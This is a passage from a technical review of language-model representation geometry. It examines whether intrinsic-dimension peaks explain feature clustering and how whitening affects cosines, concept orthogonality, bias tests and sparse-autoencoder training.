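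The samples differ too. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues computed entropy over all the tokens of one text, including the first, where massive activations usually occur. Cheng and colleagues compared the twentieth tokens of thousands of texts, so their samples never contain a first token. Some of the twentieth tokens may be full stops or line breaks that also have massive activations, but a few of these would barely change the dimension estimate. If 100 points out of 10,000 were so isolated that each one's two nearest neighbours were equally far from it, an estimate of 20 would rise only to 20.2.

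The choice of tokens is not the whole explanation. Delisle and Tan included all tokens and found that one direction held 96.7 per cent of the variance at GPT-2's middle layer, which implies a participation ratio of about 1.07. Mabrok also included all tokens and found a peak ID of 19.2 in GPT-2. The layer has about one dimension by the linear measure and about 19 by the local one.

### What a rise in estimated dimension means

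Schulte and Rügamer argue that the peak cannot be a peak in true dimension. Their proof uses the fact that nearly every operation in a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning that it increases the distance between two points by at most a constant factor $L$. A layer made of such operations maps a ball of radius $r$ around an input into a ball of radius $Lr$ around the output, so the output ball contains at least as much probability as the input ball. The probability in a small ball scales as $r^d$, where $d$ is the true dimension. If $d$ were larger after the layer than before it, the output ball would contain less probability than the input ball for small enough $r$. True dimension therefore cannot rise from layer to layer. Since the estimates do rise, Schulte and Rügamer conclude that even relative changes in the estimates do not track true dimension.

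The true dimension is not useful for language models, because there are only finitely many 20-token sequences, and a finite set of points has dimension 0 at every layer. TwoNN and GRIDE instead measure how points are spaced at the distances that occur in a sample. This spacing can still matter for clustering, because cosines and neighbour lists also come from finite samples. But a rising estimate means that the spacing has changed, which can happen in several ways.

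One of them is clustering by word. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) used samples of 10,000 passages ending in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from one to 10,000. If $N$ passages share $n$ nouns equally, each noun has $N/n$ passages. As long as the $2k$-th neighbour can be the same noun, GRIDE can measure how one word varies with context. Once $k$ reaches $N/n$, the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours must both be other nouns, and GRIDE measures how the nouns are arranged relative to one another. Osman and colleagues tested neighbourhoods of 16 to 512 points in Qwen3-8B, and the estimates fell on a single curve when plotted against neighbourhood size divided by $N/n$.

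This can reverse comparisons between groups of words. With ordinary text and a neighbourhood of 128 points, nouns in Qwen3-8B had a much higher ID than prepositions at nearly every layer. When Osman and colleagues gave both groups 25 words with 400 passages each, prepositions had the higher ID. In the first comparison, the nouns' ID reflected how more than 2,600 different words were arranged, while the prepositions' ID reflected how about 43 words varied with context.

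They confirmed that activations of the same word lie close together, as their explanation requires. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a token's nearest neighbours were other samples of the same word, up to the number available. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples, still far above chance. Clusters can therefore determine what an ID estimate measures. If ID and clustering change together across layers, that does not show that ID causes the clustering.

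### Whether the peak could create the clusters

An argument that the peak explains feature clustering needs four premises:

1. ID rises in the middle layers.
2. Cosine similarity or nearest-neighbour measures depend on ID.
3. Clusters are strongest in the same layers.
4. A higher ID makes unrelated items look more clustered.

The rise in ID is well replicated for last tokens of ordinary text, provided that "ID" means the estimate and not the true dimension.

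The link between ID and cosine similarity is much weaker than it sounds. The spread of chance cosines depends on the participation ratio, and the two kinds of dimension can differ greatly. Consider a closed curve in 20 dimensions, with coordinates

$$(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 10t, \sin 10t)$$

The curve's ID is 1, because the single number $t$ specifies each point. But all 20 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 20, and the cosines of random pairs have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22. The example with one huge coordinate has an ID of 20 and a participation ratio of about 1. So we can't tell from a rise in ID alone whether the distribution of chance cosines has widened or narrowed.

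Clusters can be strongest where ID is low rather than at its peak. Valeriani and colleagues measured the share of a point's nearest neighbours that had the same label. For proteins labelled by superfamily, a group with a common ancestor and similar structure, this share was about 0.8 in the long low-ID stretch after the peak and about 0.4 in the last layer. For images labelled by object, it was highest about 40 per cent of the way through the network, close to the dip in ID. In Llama-2-70B, reviews with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first ID minimum after a peak.

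*Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order of events in five language models answering multiple-choice questions. At each layer, the study took the activation of the prompt's last token and used IsoScore to measure how evenly the variance was spread. IsoScore rose gradually to a maximum in the middle or later layers, then dropped sharply, and clusters corresponding to the answers A, B, C and D appeared at the drop. On one dataset, agreement between k-means groups and the correct answers rose from 0.08–0.31 just before the drop to 0.39–0.88 just after it, on an index where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups. In Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.88 in a single layer. Across models and settings, a steeper drop went with higher accuracy (rank correlation −0.84), whereas the change in ID was almost unrelated to accuracy (0.03).

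These clusters lie in the directions of greatest variance. When Coskun and colleagues deleted the top ten principal components just after the drop, the clusters vanished and accuracy fell by as much as 40 per cent. Qwen3-8B lost few correct answers because the clusters re-formed in later layers. Deleting ten components at the layers before the drop made little difference. The experiment shows that removing top components can erase a cluster that the model uses. It does not prove that uneven variance itself matters, since the deleted directions also contained the answers.

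The last premise, about the direction of the effect, fails most clearly. More effective directions narrow the distribution of chance cosines, so unrelated vectors are less likely to have a high cosine. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from IsoScore, which is a rescaled participation ratio, $(\mathrm{PR} - 1)/(d - 1)$ for width $d$. Coskun and colleagues report values of about 0.004 in early layers and 0.012 at the maximum. For a model of width 4,096, these correspond to about 17 and 50 effective directions, and to chance cosines with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.14. If those directions shared the variance equally, about one unrelated pair in 60 would have a cosine above 0.5 in the early layers, compared with about one in 10,000 at the maximum. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore produce far fewer false links at the maximum than in the early layers for a set of the same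 size. A large set would still contain many at the maximum, since 10,000 items form about 50 million pairs, of which about 5,000 would pass the threshold by chance.

The narrower spread can still affect comparisons between layers. A cosine of 0.5 is about two standard deviations above chance with 17 directions and about three and a half with 50. If a study reports clusters by their statistical significance, the middle layers can look more clustered even though the members of each group are no more similar than in other layers. The higher significance means the evidence of clustering is stronger in the middle layers, but it doesn't mean that the model groups its concepts more tightly there.

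After the maximum, chance cosines become wider again, probably because the answer clusters that appear there themselves concentrate the variance.

### Distance concentration and hubs

Dimension can also affect clustering because the distances between random points become more alike as the number of directions grows, an effect called distance concentration. For normally distributed data, distances vary around their average by about $1/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{PR}}$, or 17 per cent with 17 effective directions and 10 per cent with 50. This makes groups harder to find by comparing distances within and between them. Neighbour rankings also become less stable. At an ID of 20, a change of a few per cent in one distance can swap a point's first and second neighbours. Both effects tend to blur real clusters and are unlikely to create false ones.

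Hubness is a more plausible source of false clusters. A hub is an item that appears among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Hubs arise because a point near the centre of the data is closer than average to every other point. This hardly matters in a few dimensions, since each point has neighbours much closer to it than the centre is. With 10,000 normally distributed points in five dimensions, a typical point's nearest neighbour is only about 15 per cent as far away as a random point. In 20 dimensions it is about half as far away, so central points are more likely to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. If a researcher links every item to its nearest neighbours and treats each connected set as a cluster, a single hub can join many items that have nothing else in common.

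The size of the effect depends strongly on the number of dimensions. A point at the exact centre of the same 20-dimensional sample would not be among the 100 nearest neighbours of a typical point, but in 100 dimensions it would probably be the nearest neighbour of almost every point. If the measured IDs of around 20 are roughly right, the peak alone should produce only moderate hubs, though hubs could be a larger problem if the estimators greatly underestimate the true dimension. No published study appears to have counted hubs layer by layer and compared them with the ID profile.

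Cosine similarity removes hubs caused by differences in vector length, but a shared offset creates others, because vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the offset have high cosine similarity with all the others. Centring removes these hubs. A researcher can look for remaining hubs by counting how often each item appears in the other items' lists of ten nearest neighbours. The average count is always ten, so an item that appears hundreds of times needs explaining before anyone interprets its neighbours as related concepts.

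### Whether learned abstraction explains both

The peak and the clusters more plausibly have a common cause. As a model combines words into phrases and meanings, its activations vary in more ways, which raises ID. The same process could place texts with related meanings near one another.

The shuffled-text control supports the first half of this account. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency, so the samples should end in a similarly varied set of words, and the effect that Osman and colleagues found cannot easily explain why shuffled text has a lower ID. Shuffling does remove the relation between the last word and the words before it. However, shuffled text is also unlike the training data, and the model predicts it poorly. The control shows that the peak depends on coherent context, but not that abstraction in particular raises it.

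Cheng and colleagues probed each layer with small classifiers trained to detect swapped words, out-of-place words and clauses in the wrong order. Accuracy generally reached or neared its maximum within the peak, then stayed roughly level. Over the same layers, the sentence's length and the words it contained became harder to recover. Baroni and colleagues repeated the tests for syntax and meaning on their six models and found the same overall trend, though the results were noisier.

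Baroni and colleagues also compared sentences that differ in structure but barely in wording. One set had four clauses joined by "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". The other used "that" instead, which nests each clause inside the one before. The nested sentences had a higher ID in all six models, and in most of them the difference emerged at or just before the usual peak. Both sets end in the same words, so vocabulary cannot explain the difference. In four of the six models, removing a single layer within the peak was especially likely to change the model's next-word prediction for nested sentences. This shows that these layers matter for processing structure, but not that they matter because of their high ID.

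Cheng and colleagues also found that models whose peak began earlier predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the onset of the peak and prediction error (p = 0.01). The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the 15 data points come from only five models.

The second half of the account, from abstraction to clusters, has less support. A trained classifier can detect a property in an activation even if texts with that property don't form a group. Valeriani and colleagues relied on nearest neighbours, which do require grouping, and found the strongest results after the peak. They also averaged over tokens and mostly studied proteins and images, so the methods are not directly comparable. Still, both sets of findings fit a sequence in which information about meaning becomes available during the peak and clusters form later, as variance concentrates on the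 distinctions the model needs. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports a similar delay in Qwen3 and KaLM, where the layers that best predicted human brain activity came immediately after the last high-ID phase.

No experiment has yet changed intrinsic dimension (ID) at a layer while preserving the distinctions the model has learned, so ID could still affect clustering directly. But the common-cause account explains why the peak depends on training and coherent text, which an argument from geometry alone does not.

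### Whether the peak survives standardisation

TwoNN and GRIDE use Euclidean distances. Standardisation changes these distances but centring does not, so the centring step in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) has no effect on its ID estimates.

In theory, standardisation should not matter either. Stretching a set of points by a different nonzero factor along each coordinate does not change its true dimension, and if the density is constant across each neighbourhood, the distribution of TwoNN ratios stays the same too. With 10,000 points in about 20 dimensions, neighbourhoods are too large to rely on that assumption. If one coordinate has very high variance, a point's neighbours are restricted to those with nearly the same value on it, as if the sample were much smaller. Small samples tend to give estimates that are too low, so standardisation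 would raise the estimate by removing this restriction. It could also raise the estimate spuriously, by amplifying coordinates that are mostly noise.

Both effects could vary with depth, since rogue dimensions are much stronger in some layers than in others. Some of the rise and fall in ID could therefore come from one or two coordinates dominating the distances in certain layers. This is a real possibility for GPT-2, where Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the coordinates with the highest variance left the distances at layers 8 and 9 almost unrelated to the original ones.

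No published study appears to have estimated the ID profile of a language model before and after standardisation. The closest evidence is from Valeriani and colleagues, who took their vectors after a normalisation step and still found a peak. Their profiles barely changed when they took the vectors from other points in each block. But normalisation does not give every coordinate equal variance, and they studied protein and image models. Testing a language model would require only standardising activations that researchers have already collected and running the same estimator again.

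## Whitening and the orthogonality it produces

Standardisation gives every coordinate the same variance but leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. Whitening gives every *direction* the same variance, so it can also correct a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates. But when all directions have equal variance, most vectors are nearly orthogonal, whatever they represent. Researchers have disagreed about whether this effect alone explains the well-known finding that language models represent related concepts as orthogonal directions.

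### How whitening changes a cosine

Let $\mu$ be the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of a sample of activations. Write $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal directions and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds their variances. The two common versions of whitening are

$$z_{\text{PCA}} = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (x - \mu), \qquad z_{\text{ZCA}} = U \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (x - \mu)$$

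Both subtract the mean and divide the component along each principal direction by its standard deviation. ZCA then rotates the result back to the original coordinates, which keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the originals. The two versions differ only by a rotation, so they give the same cosines. For centred vectors $u$ and $v$, the dot product after whitening is $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$, and the cosine is

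$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}}$$

Whitening is equivalent to leaving the vectors unchanged and using an inner product that divides each principal direction's contribution by the variance along that direction.

In the earlier example with coordinate variances of 100 and 1, whitening turns $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ into $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so their cosine falls from 0.98 to 0. Standardisation does the same, but if the data were first rotated by 45 degrees, only whitening would still give 0.

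The choice between the raw and whitened cosine depends on what the second coordinate represents. If it represents sentiment, the raw cosine hid a real difference, but if it is noise, whitening has made two measurements of the same thing look unrelated. When there are many noisy dimensions, whitening can make weak noise overwhelm a strong signal. Suppose ten directions with variance 1 carry meaning and a hundred directions with variance 0.01 carry noise. Two activations that agree exactly on the first ten and are unrelated on the rest have a cosine of about 10/11, or 0.91. After whitening, all 110 directions count equally, and the cosine falls to about 10/110, or 0.09.

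### How whitening can erase clusters

Whitening a small set of vectors by its own covariance removes every difference in how similar they are. Let the rows of $X$ be $n$ centred vectors in a space of at least $n-1$ dimensions, with no linear relation among them except that they sum to zero. The singular value decomposition is $X = P S Q^\top$, where $S$ holds the amount of variation in each direction. Whitening the directions in which the vectors vary gives $Z = \sqrt{n-1}\, P Q^\top$, and the dot products between the whitened vectors are

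$$Z Z^\top = (n-1)\, P P^\top = (n-1)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{n} \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)$$

The last step holds because $P P^\top$ projects onto the lists of $n$ numbers that sum to zero, and there is only one such projection. Neither $S$ nor $Q$ appears in the result. Every pair of vectors has the same cosine:

$$\frac{-(n-1)/n}{(n-1)^2/n} = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

Whitening five nearly identical vectors for happy sentences together with five for sad ones would make every pairwise cosine −0.11. For Hollowell's 171 emotion vectors, every pairwise cosine would be −0.006, so no clustering algorithm could recover the groups.

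If there are more vectors than dimensions, some pairs can remain more similar than others, but whitening still fixes the overall spread. If the whitened vectors have equal lengths, the average squared cosine over all pairs is

$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}$$

For large $n$ this is about $1/d$, the value for random directions. Whitened vectors are therefore nearly orthogonal on average whatever the model, and only the pattern of which pairs have higher cosines can be informative about it.

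Estimating the covariance from a large separate sample prevents this exact cancellation, but whitening can still hide real clusters if that sample contains them too. Suppose activations of width 4,096 form ten equally spaced clusters, with a little scatter in every direction. The differences between clusters lie in nine directions. Before whitening, two members of a cluster could have a cosine of 0.99. Whitening gives all 4,096 directions equal variance, so the pair's expected cosine falls to about 9/4,096, or 0.002. Cosines between random vectors of this width have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the pair looks unrelated.

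Averaging many activations reduces the scatter and restores some of the similarity. In the same example, the averages of two separate sets of 100 group members would have a whitened cosine of about 0.18, and with sets of 1,000 it would be about 0.69. Whitening is therefore much safer for concept vectors built from many examples than for single-token activations.

### Choosing the sample and the amount of shrinkage

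A sample with barely more vectors than dimensions gives poor estimates of the small variances, which have the largest effect on whitening. Even if every direction truly has variance 1, the estimated variances of $n$ independent vectors range from about $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. For $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 10{,}000$, they range from 0.13 to 2.69, so whitening would stretch some directions about 4.6 times as much as others because of sampling error alone. With 100,000 vectors, the ratio falls to about 1.5. Tokens from the same passage are related, so a sample of tokens is effectively smaller than its token count.

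The sample should also come from the same layer as the vectors being compared and use the same kind of averaging. Like the mean, the covariance depends on whether each vocabulary entry counts once or as often as it occurs in text.

Shrinkage limits how much whitening amplifies quiet directions. The Ledoit–Wolf method replaces the sample covariance $S$ with

$$\hat{\Sigma} = (1-\alpha)\, S + \alpha\, \bar{\lambda} I$$

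where $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average variance over all directions, and the method estimates $\alpha$ from the data. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives full whitening, and $\alpha = 1$ gives centring alone. In the example with variances 100 and 1, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ changes the variances to about 95 and 6, and the cosine becomes 0.72 instead of 0. An amount of shrinkage that seems small can therefore determine whether two vectors look related, so researchers should report it and check whether their result depends on it.

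### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave a theoretical reason for whitening, which is usually just a statistical correction. Their argument concerns only the last step of a language model, which gives token $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation for text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves every probability unchanged but can change the cosines between unembedding vectors. Training on these probabilities therefore doesn't determine which inner product to use.

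This is a problem if all invertible maps count as irrelevant changes to a representation, but not if only rotations do, because rotations preserve cosines. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product using pairs of concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. For example, language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions for separable concepts orthogonal. To find one, they assume that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary has independent values on any two separable concepts. Knowing that a word is French, for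 instance, barely helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman.

These requirements leave $d$ numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1, which gives the inner product $\gamma^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \gamma'$, the same one that whitening the unembedding vectors produces. They acknowledge that they have no principled reason to prefer this choice. The definition requires separable concepts to be orthogonal, so the empirical question is whether the inverse covariance makes them orthogonal.

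### The dispute over hierarchical concepts

A second paper by the group extends the theory to categories that contain other categories. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, require that adding the vector for "animal" to the final activation make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. If such vectors exist, it follows that the animal vector is orthogonal to the difference between the mammal vector and the animal vector:

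$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}})$$

The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, form the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. In the simplest case the polytope is a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions.

They tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They whitened the unembedding vectors, then estimated a vector for each category with a variant of linear discriminant analysis that favours directions on which the category's words have high and similar scores. The cosines predicted to be 0 were close to 0 in Gemma-2B, and results for Llama-3-8B were largely the same. With centring alone, the cosines in Gemma-2B were not close to 0, so the orthogonality depends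 on whitening.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, applied the same code to words that should not show this structure. They plotted words for joy against axes built from "sadness" and from all emotions. They expected the joy words to have negative values on the sadness axis, but the values were centred on zero, much as in the original plots for animals. Five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also appeared orthogonal and formed a simplex. The same happened with the animal categories when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones.

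Their theoretical argument starts from a vocabulary no larger than the width of the model. Whitening can then make all the token vectors orthogonal, apart from the small effect of centring. Take six tokens, *a* to *f*, as orthogonal unit vectors, and invent a category containing *a*, *b* and *c* with a subcategory containing only *a*. If each category's vector is the average of its tokens, then

$$\ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot \ell_{\text{child}} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

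so the parent is exactly orthogonal to the child minus the parent, although the categories mean nothing. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal, but whitening makes the typical cosine between them only about 0.022. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality and polytopes are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

The critique also has weaknesses. A reader objected in the comments that the plots would look the same for any nested categories, because the words for mammals help determine both the mammal axis and the animal axis. If so, the plots can't support either side. Park replied that the emotion plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When the vectors for sadness and joy were both estimated from the critics' own word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the spread expected by chance in 2,048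 dimensions, so they are not orthogonal. A positive cosine makes sense if both vectors contain a common "emotion" component. There is also no strong reason to expect a negative one, because many sentences make both "joy" and "sadness" more likely than an unrelated word such as "carburettor".

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked adequate baselines, and later versions of the paper added several. The most important one randomly reassigns the unembedding vectors to tokens. This keeps the nested word lists but removes any link between a vector and its word's meaning.

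| Result in Gemma-2B | With shuffled vectors |
|---|---|
| Category vectors form a simplex | Expected for almost any vectors |
| Child minus parent is orthogonal to parent, using all words | Still orthogonal |
| The same, with a separate random 70% of words for each category | Cosines clearly negative, around −0.2 |
| Held-out words score near 1 on their category's vector | Scores near 0 |
| Sibling categories, such as bird and mammal, have similar vectors | Nearly orthogonal |

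The first two results support the critics. Any small set of vectors in general position forms a simplex, and nested lists of random vectors produce orthogonality for the reason given in the six-token example. The other three results are not trivial consequences of whitening or high dimension.

The third result depends on breaking the nesting by sampling 70 per cent of each category's words separately. The parent's sample then lacks some of the child's words, so the exact cancellation fails. For averages of random vectors, the expected cosine is −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 when it has three times as many, which matches the shuffled result. With the real vectors, the cosines stayed close to 0, which suggests that the words in a category share a component that hardly depends on which words are sampled. The samples still overlap, so using entirely separate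 words for parent and child would be a stricter test.

Another check in the paper is weaker evidence against a high-dimensional artefact than Park and colleagues suggest. They replaced the true parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0. But this would also happen if $c$ and $p$ were unrelated orthogonal vectors of equal length, because $c - p$ contains $-p$ and so has a cosine of −0.71 with $p$.

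In the other check, adding the plant-animal contrast vector changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by an average of 5.1, and those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. These changes are dot products between the added vector and differences of token vectors. The test also used all the words, so nested lists of random vectors should produce the same pattern of one large change and one near zero.

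The evidence for shared category components is stronger than the evidence that exact orthogonality matters. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also finds that the hierarchical structure is real and robust, but derives it from how often words appear near each other. In both word2vec and language models, the first principal components separate broad categories and later ones separate finer categories. Whitening would keep these directions but remove the differences in variance that order them from broad to fine.

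The theory also covers only the final layer, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of internal layers an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method requires concepts with single-token names, so it can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. That paper uses a different method to study such cases in the intermediate layers.

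### Whitening in tests of word association

The Word Embedding Association Test measures bias by comparing cosines. For example, it can check whether names common among European Americans are closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans are. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* ran ten such tests on seven models before and after ZCA whitening. It estimated each covariance from a separate sample of up to 100,000 words or sentences, and added 0.001 to every variance to avoid extreme stretching.

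Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests of racial bias. Four of the gains were in tests for two well-established human associations, that flowers are more pleasant than insects and that musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons. In GPT-2, the effect size for instruments and weapons changed from −0.87, the opposite of the human association, to 1.05. Raw cosines had therefore exaggerated some associations and hidden others. Some results probably crossed the significance threshold after only a small change. In total, 29 of the 70 either crossed the threshold or changed in effect size by more than 0.5, which is conventionally a medium effect.

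Human similarity ratings help to show whether whitening improves cosines. On a standard set of word pairs, whitening raised GPT-2's rank correlation with the ratings from 0.263 to 0.620. GPT-2's raw vectors had an average cosine of 0.997, so there was much to correct. For word2vec, whose average cosine was only 0.059, the changes were small and mixed. On sentence pairs, whitening lowered BERT's correlation from 0.633 to 0.578 and also lowered the scores of two models trained specifically to compare sentences. Parupudi's results for removing top components had the same pattern.

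Standardisation also restored much of the agreement with human ratings in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, so GPT-2's improvement doesn't show that full whitening was necessary.

### Whitening to align concepts across languages

If the causal inner product captures how models represent concepts, it should help match concepts between languages. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested this on 17 models and four language pairs in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*. They took a concept vector from one language, whitened it with that language's unembedding vectors, rotated it into the other language's space, and reversed the whitening there. They then measured its cosine similarity with the other language's vector for the same concept.

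Whitening outperformed a plain rotation in 50.3 per cent of cases, and a control with the same variances but random principal directions did so in 51.0 per cent ($p = 0.95$ for the difference). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from dampening large variances rather than from the specific directions. But both rates are close to 50 per cent, and both versions raised the cosine by only about 0.001, so there was hardly any benefit to explain. Acharya and colleagues also added 0.1 to every variance before whitening. If most of the variances were well below 0.1, both versions would have been close to a plain rotation, and the comparison would provide little evidence about the causal inner product.

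Their second finding suggests why whitening could still help in other settings. They measured where concept vectors from the last layer lie relative to the principal directions of the unembedding vectors. On average, half of a concept vector's squared length lay in low-variance directions that held about 7 per cent of the total variance, compared with 24 per cent for random vectors. Whitening amplifies these directions and would therefore make such concepts easier to distinguish. Concepts computed from differences between unembedding vectors were instead concentrated in high-variance directions.

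In three of the 17 models (two Llama 3.2 models and OLMoE), concept vectors were no more concentrated in low-variance directions than random vectors by this measure. Subtracting paired activations also cancels whatever the pairs share, which could remove high-variance components and so produce the pattern in the other models. Acharya and colleagues tried to rule this out with linear probes, but on their main index the probe directions in Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.185, close to the −0.175 they report for random directions. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B scored −0.240, which is better evidence that the pattern does not come from subtraction.

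### Whitening before training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE normally learns from raw activations, so directions with large variance dominate its reconstruction error. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened the activations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before passing them to the SAE, then reversed the whitening before measuring the error. They trained ReLU SAEs, whose loss penalizes the total strength of active entries, and Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of entries active. The table gives average scores on SAEBench, a set of standard tests, where higher is better.

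| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved scores for both ReLU and Top-K SAEs on sparse probing, which measures how well the single best SAE entry predicts a property of the text. The other two interpretability tests remove selected entries and check whether only the intended information disappears. Whitening improved the scores of ReLU SAEs on these tests but made no significant difference to Top-K SAEs. The paper reports a 372 per cent increase in targeted probe perturbation for ReLU SAEs, but their whitened score is still below that of an ordinary Top-K SAE.

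Part of the ReLU improvement could come from a change in sparsity. The sparsity penalty applies in the whitened space, where activations have a different scale, so the same coefficient may leave a different number of latents active. Top-K SAEs avoid this problem because they fix that number, which makes the improvement in sparse probing the most reliable gain.

Both kinds of SAE explained about 5 per cent less variance after whitening and preserved the model's predictions slightly less well. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may lead the SAE to use some of its capacity on noisy directions. Whitening also makes the angles between features ambiguous, because a decoder direction $d_i$ in the whitened space becomes $\Sigma^{1/2} d_i$ in the original one. Two features can therefore be orthogonal in one space and similar in the other, so reports of clusters among these features need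 to specify which space the cosines come from.

### Choosing a correction

The best correction depends on which distortion is present, and several of them can be present at once.

| Distortion | First correction to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values on a few tokens | Exclude those tokens | A poor cutoff misses some or removes ordinary tokens |
| Shared offset | Centring | The result depends on which texts set the mean |
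| A few coordinates with very high variance | Standardisation | It amplifies coordinates that contain only noise |
| A few dominant directions spread over many coordinates | Top-component removal | It can delete meaningful distinctions |
| Unequal variance and correlation across many directions | Whitening with shrinkage | It amplifies noise and can hide real clusters |

The first correction is for extreme tokens, because they distort the mean and covariance that every other correction uses. Centring usually comes next, but differences of means don't need it because any common offset has already cancelled. After that, comparing the share of variance in the highest-variance coordinate with the share in the top principal direction shows whether standardisation is likely to be enough.

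If the only question is whether a cosine is higher than chance, comparing it with a covariance-matched baseline is sometimes better than transforming the vectors, because it avoids amplifying noise. Whitening is more useful when a few directions dominate the ranking of pairs and make it doubtful.

The effect of whitening also depends on the method used afterwards. Whitening doesn't limit what an unregularised linear classifier can learn, because the classifier's weights can compensate for any invertible rescaling. But it can harm methods that rely on distances or cosines, such as nearest-neighbour classification and k-means. In the models that Coskun and colleagues studied, the clusters for answers A to D lay in the ten directions of greatest variance, which whitening shrinks most.

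For the same reason, a cluster that disappears after whitening isn't necessarily an artefact. A researcher can check by averaging more examples per concept, increasing the shrinkage, and repeating the analysis with shuffled labels. If the cluster returns with the real labels but not the shuffled ones, noise probably hid it.

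## Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers developed whitening and the other corrections mainly for activations, but many reported clusters consist of SAE decoder directions. These directions don't necessarily contain the offset that all activations share, but they can still cluster for reasons that have little to do with meaning. One way to test whether a cluster reflects meaning is to compare it with non-geometric evidence, such as which features are active in the same texts.

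### Grouping features by when they fire

An SAE feature fires on a token when the SAE uses it to reconstruct the token's activation. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether features that fire in the same texts also have similar decoder directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. On average, 41 features fire on each token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text and code, and divided each document into at most four blocks of 256 tokens. For each block, they recorded which features fired with a strength above 1.

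They tried five measures of co-occurrence. The one that best matched the geometry was the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If features $i$ and $j$ fire in shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the blocks, and both fire in a share $p_{ij}$, then

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

Li and colleagues used spectral clustering on these values to divide the features into groups they call lobes. This step did not use the decoder directions.

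Dividing the features into two lobes produced one that fired mostly on code and mathematics and another that fired mostly on English text. Dividing them into three split the English lobe into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary debates, and one for scientific papers.

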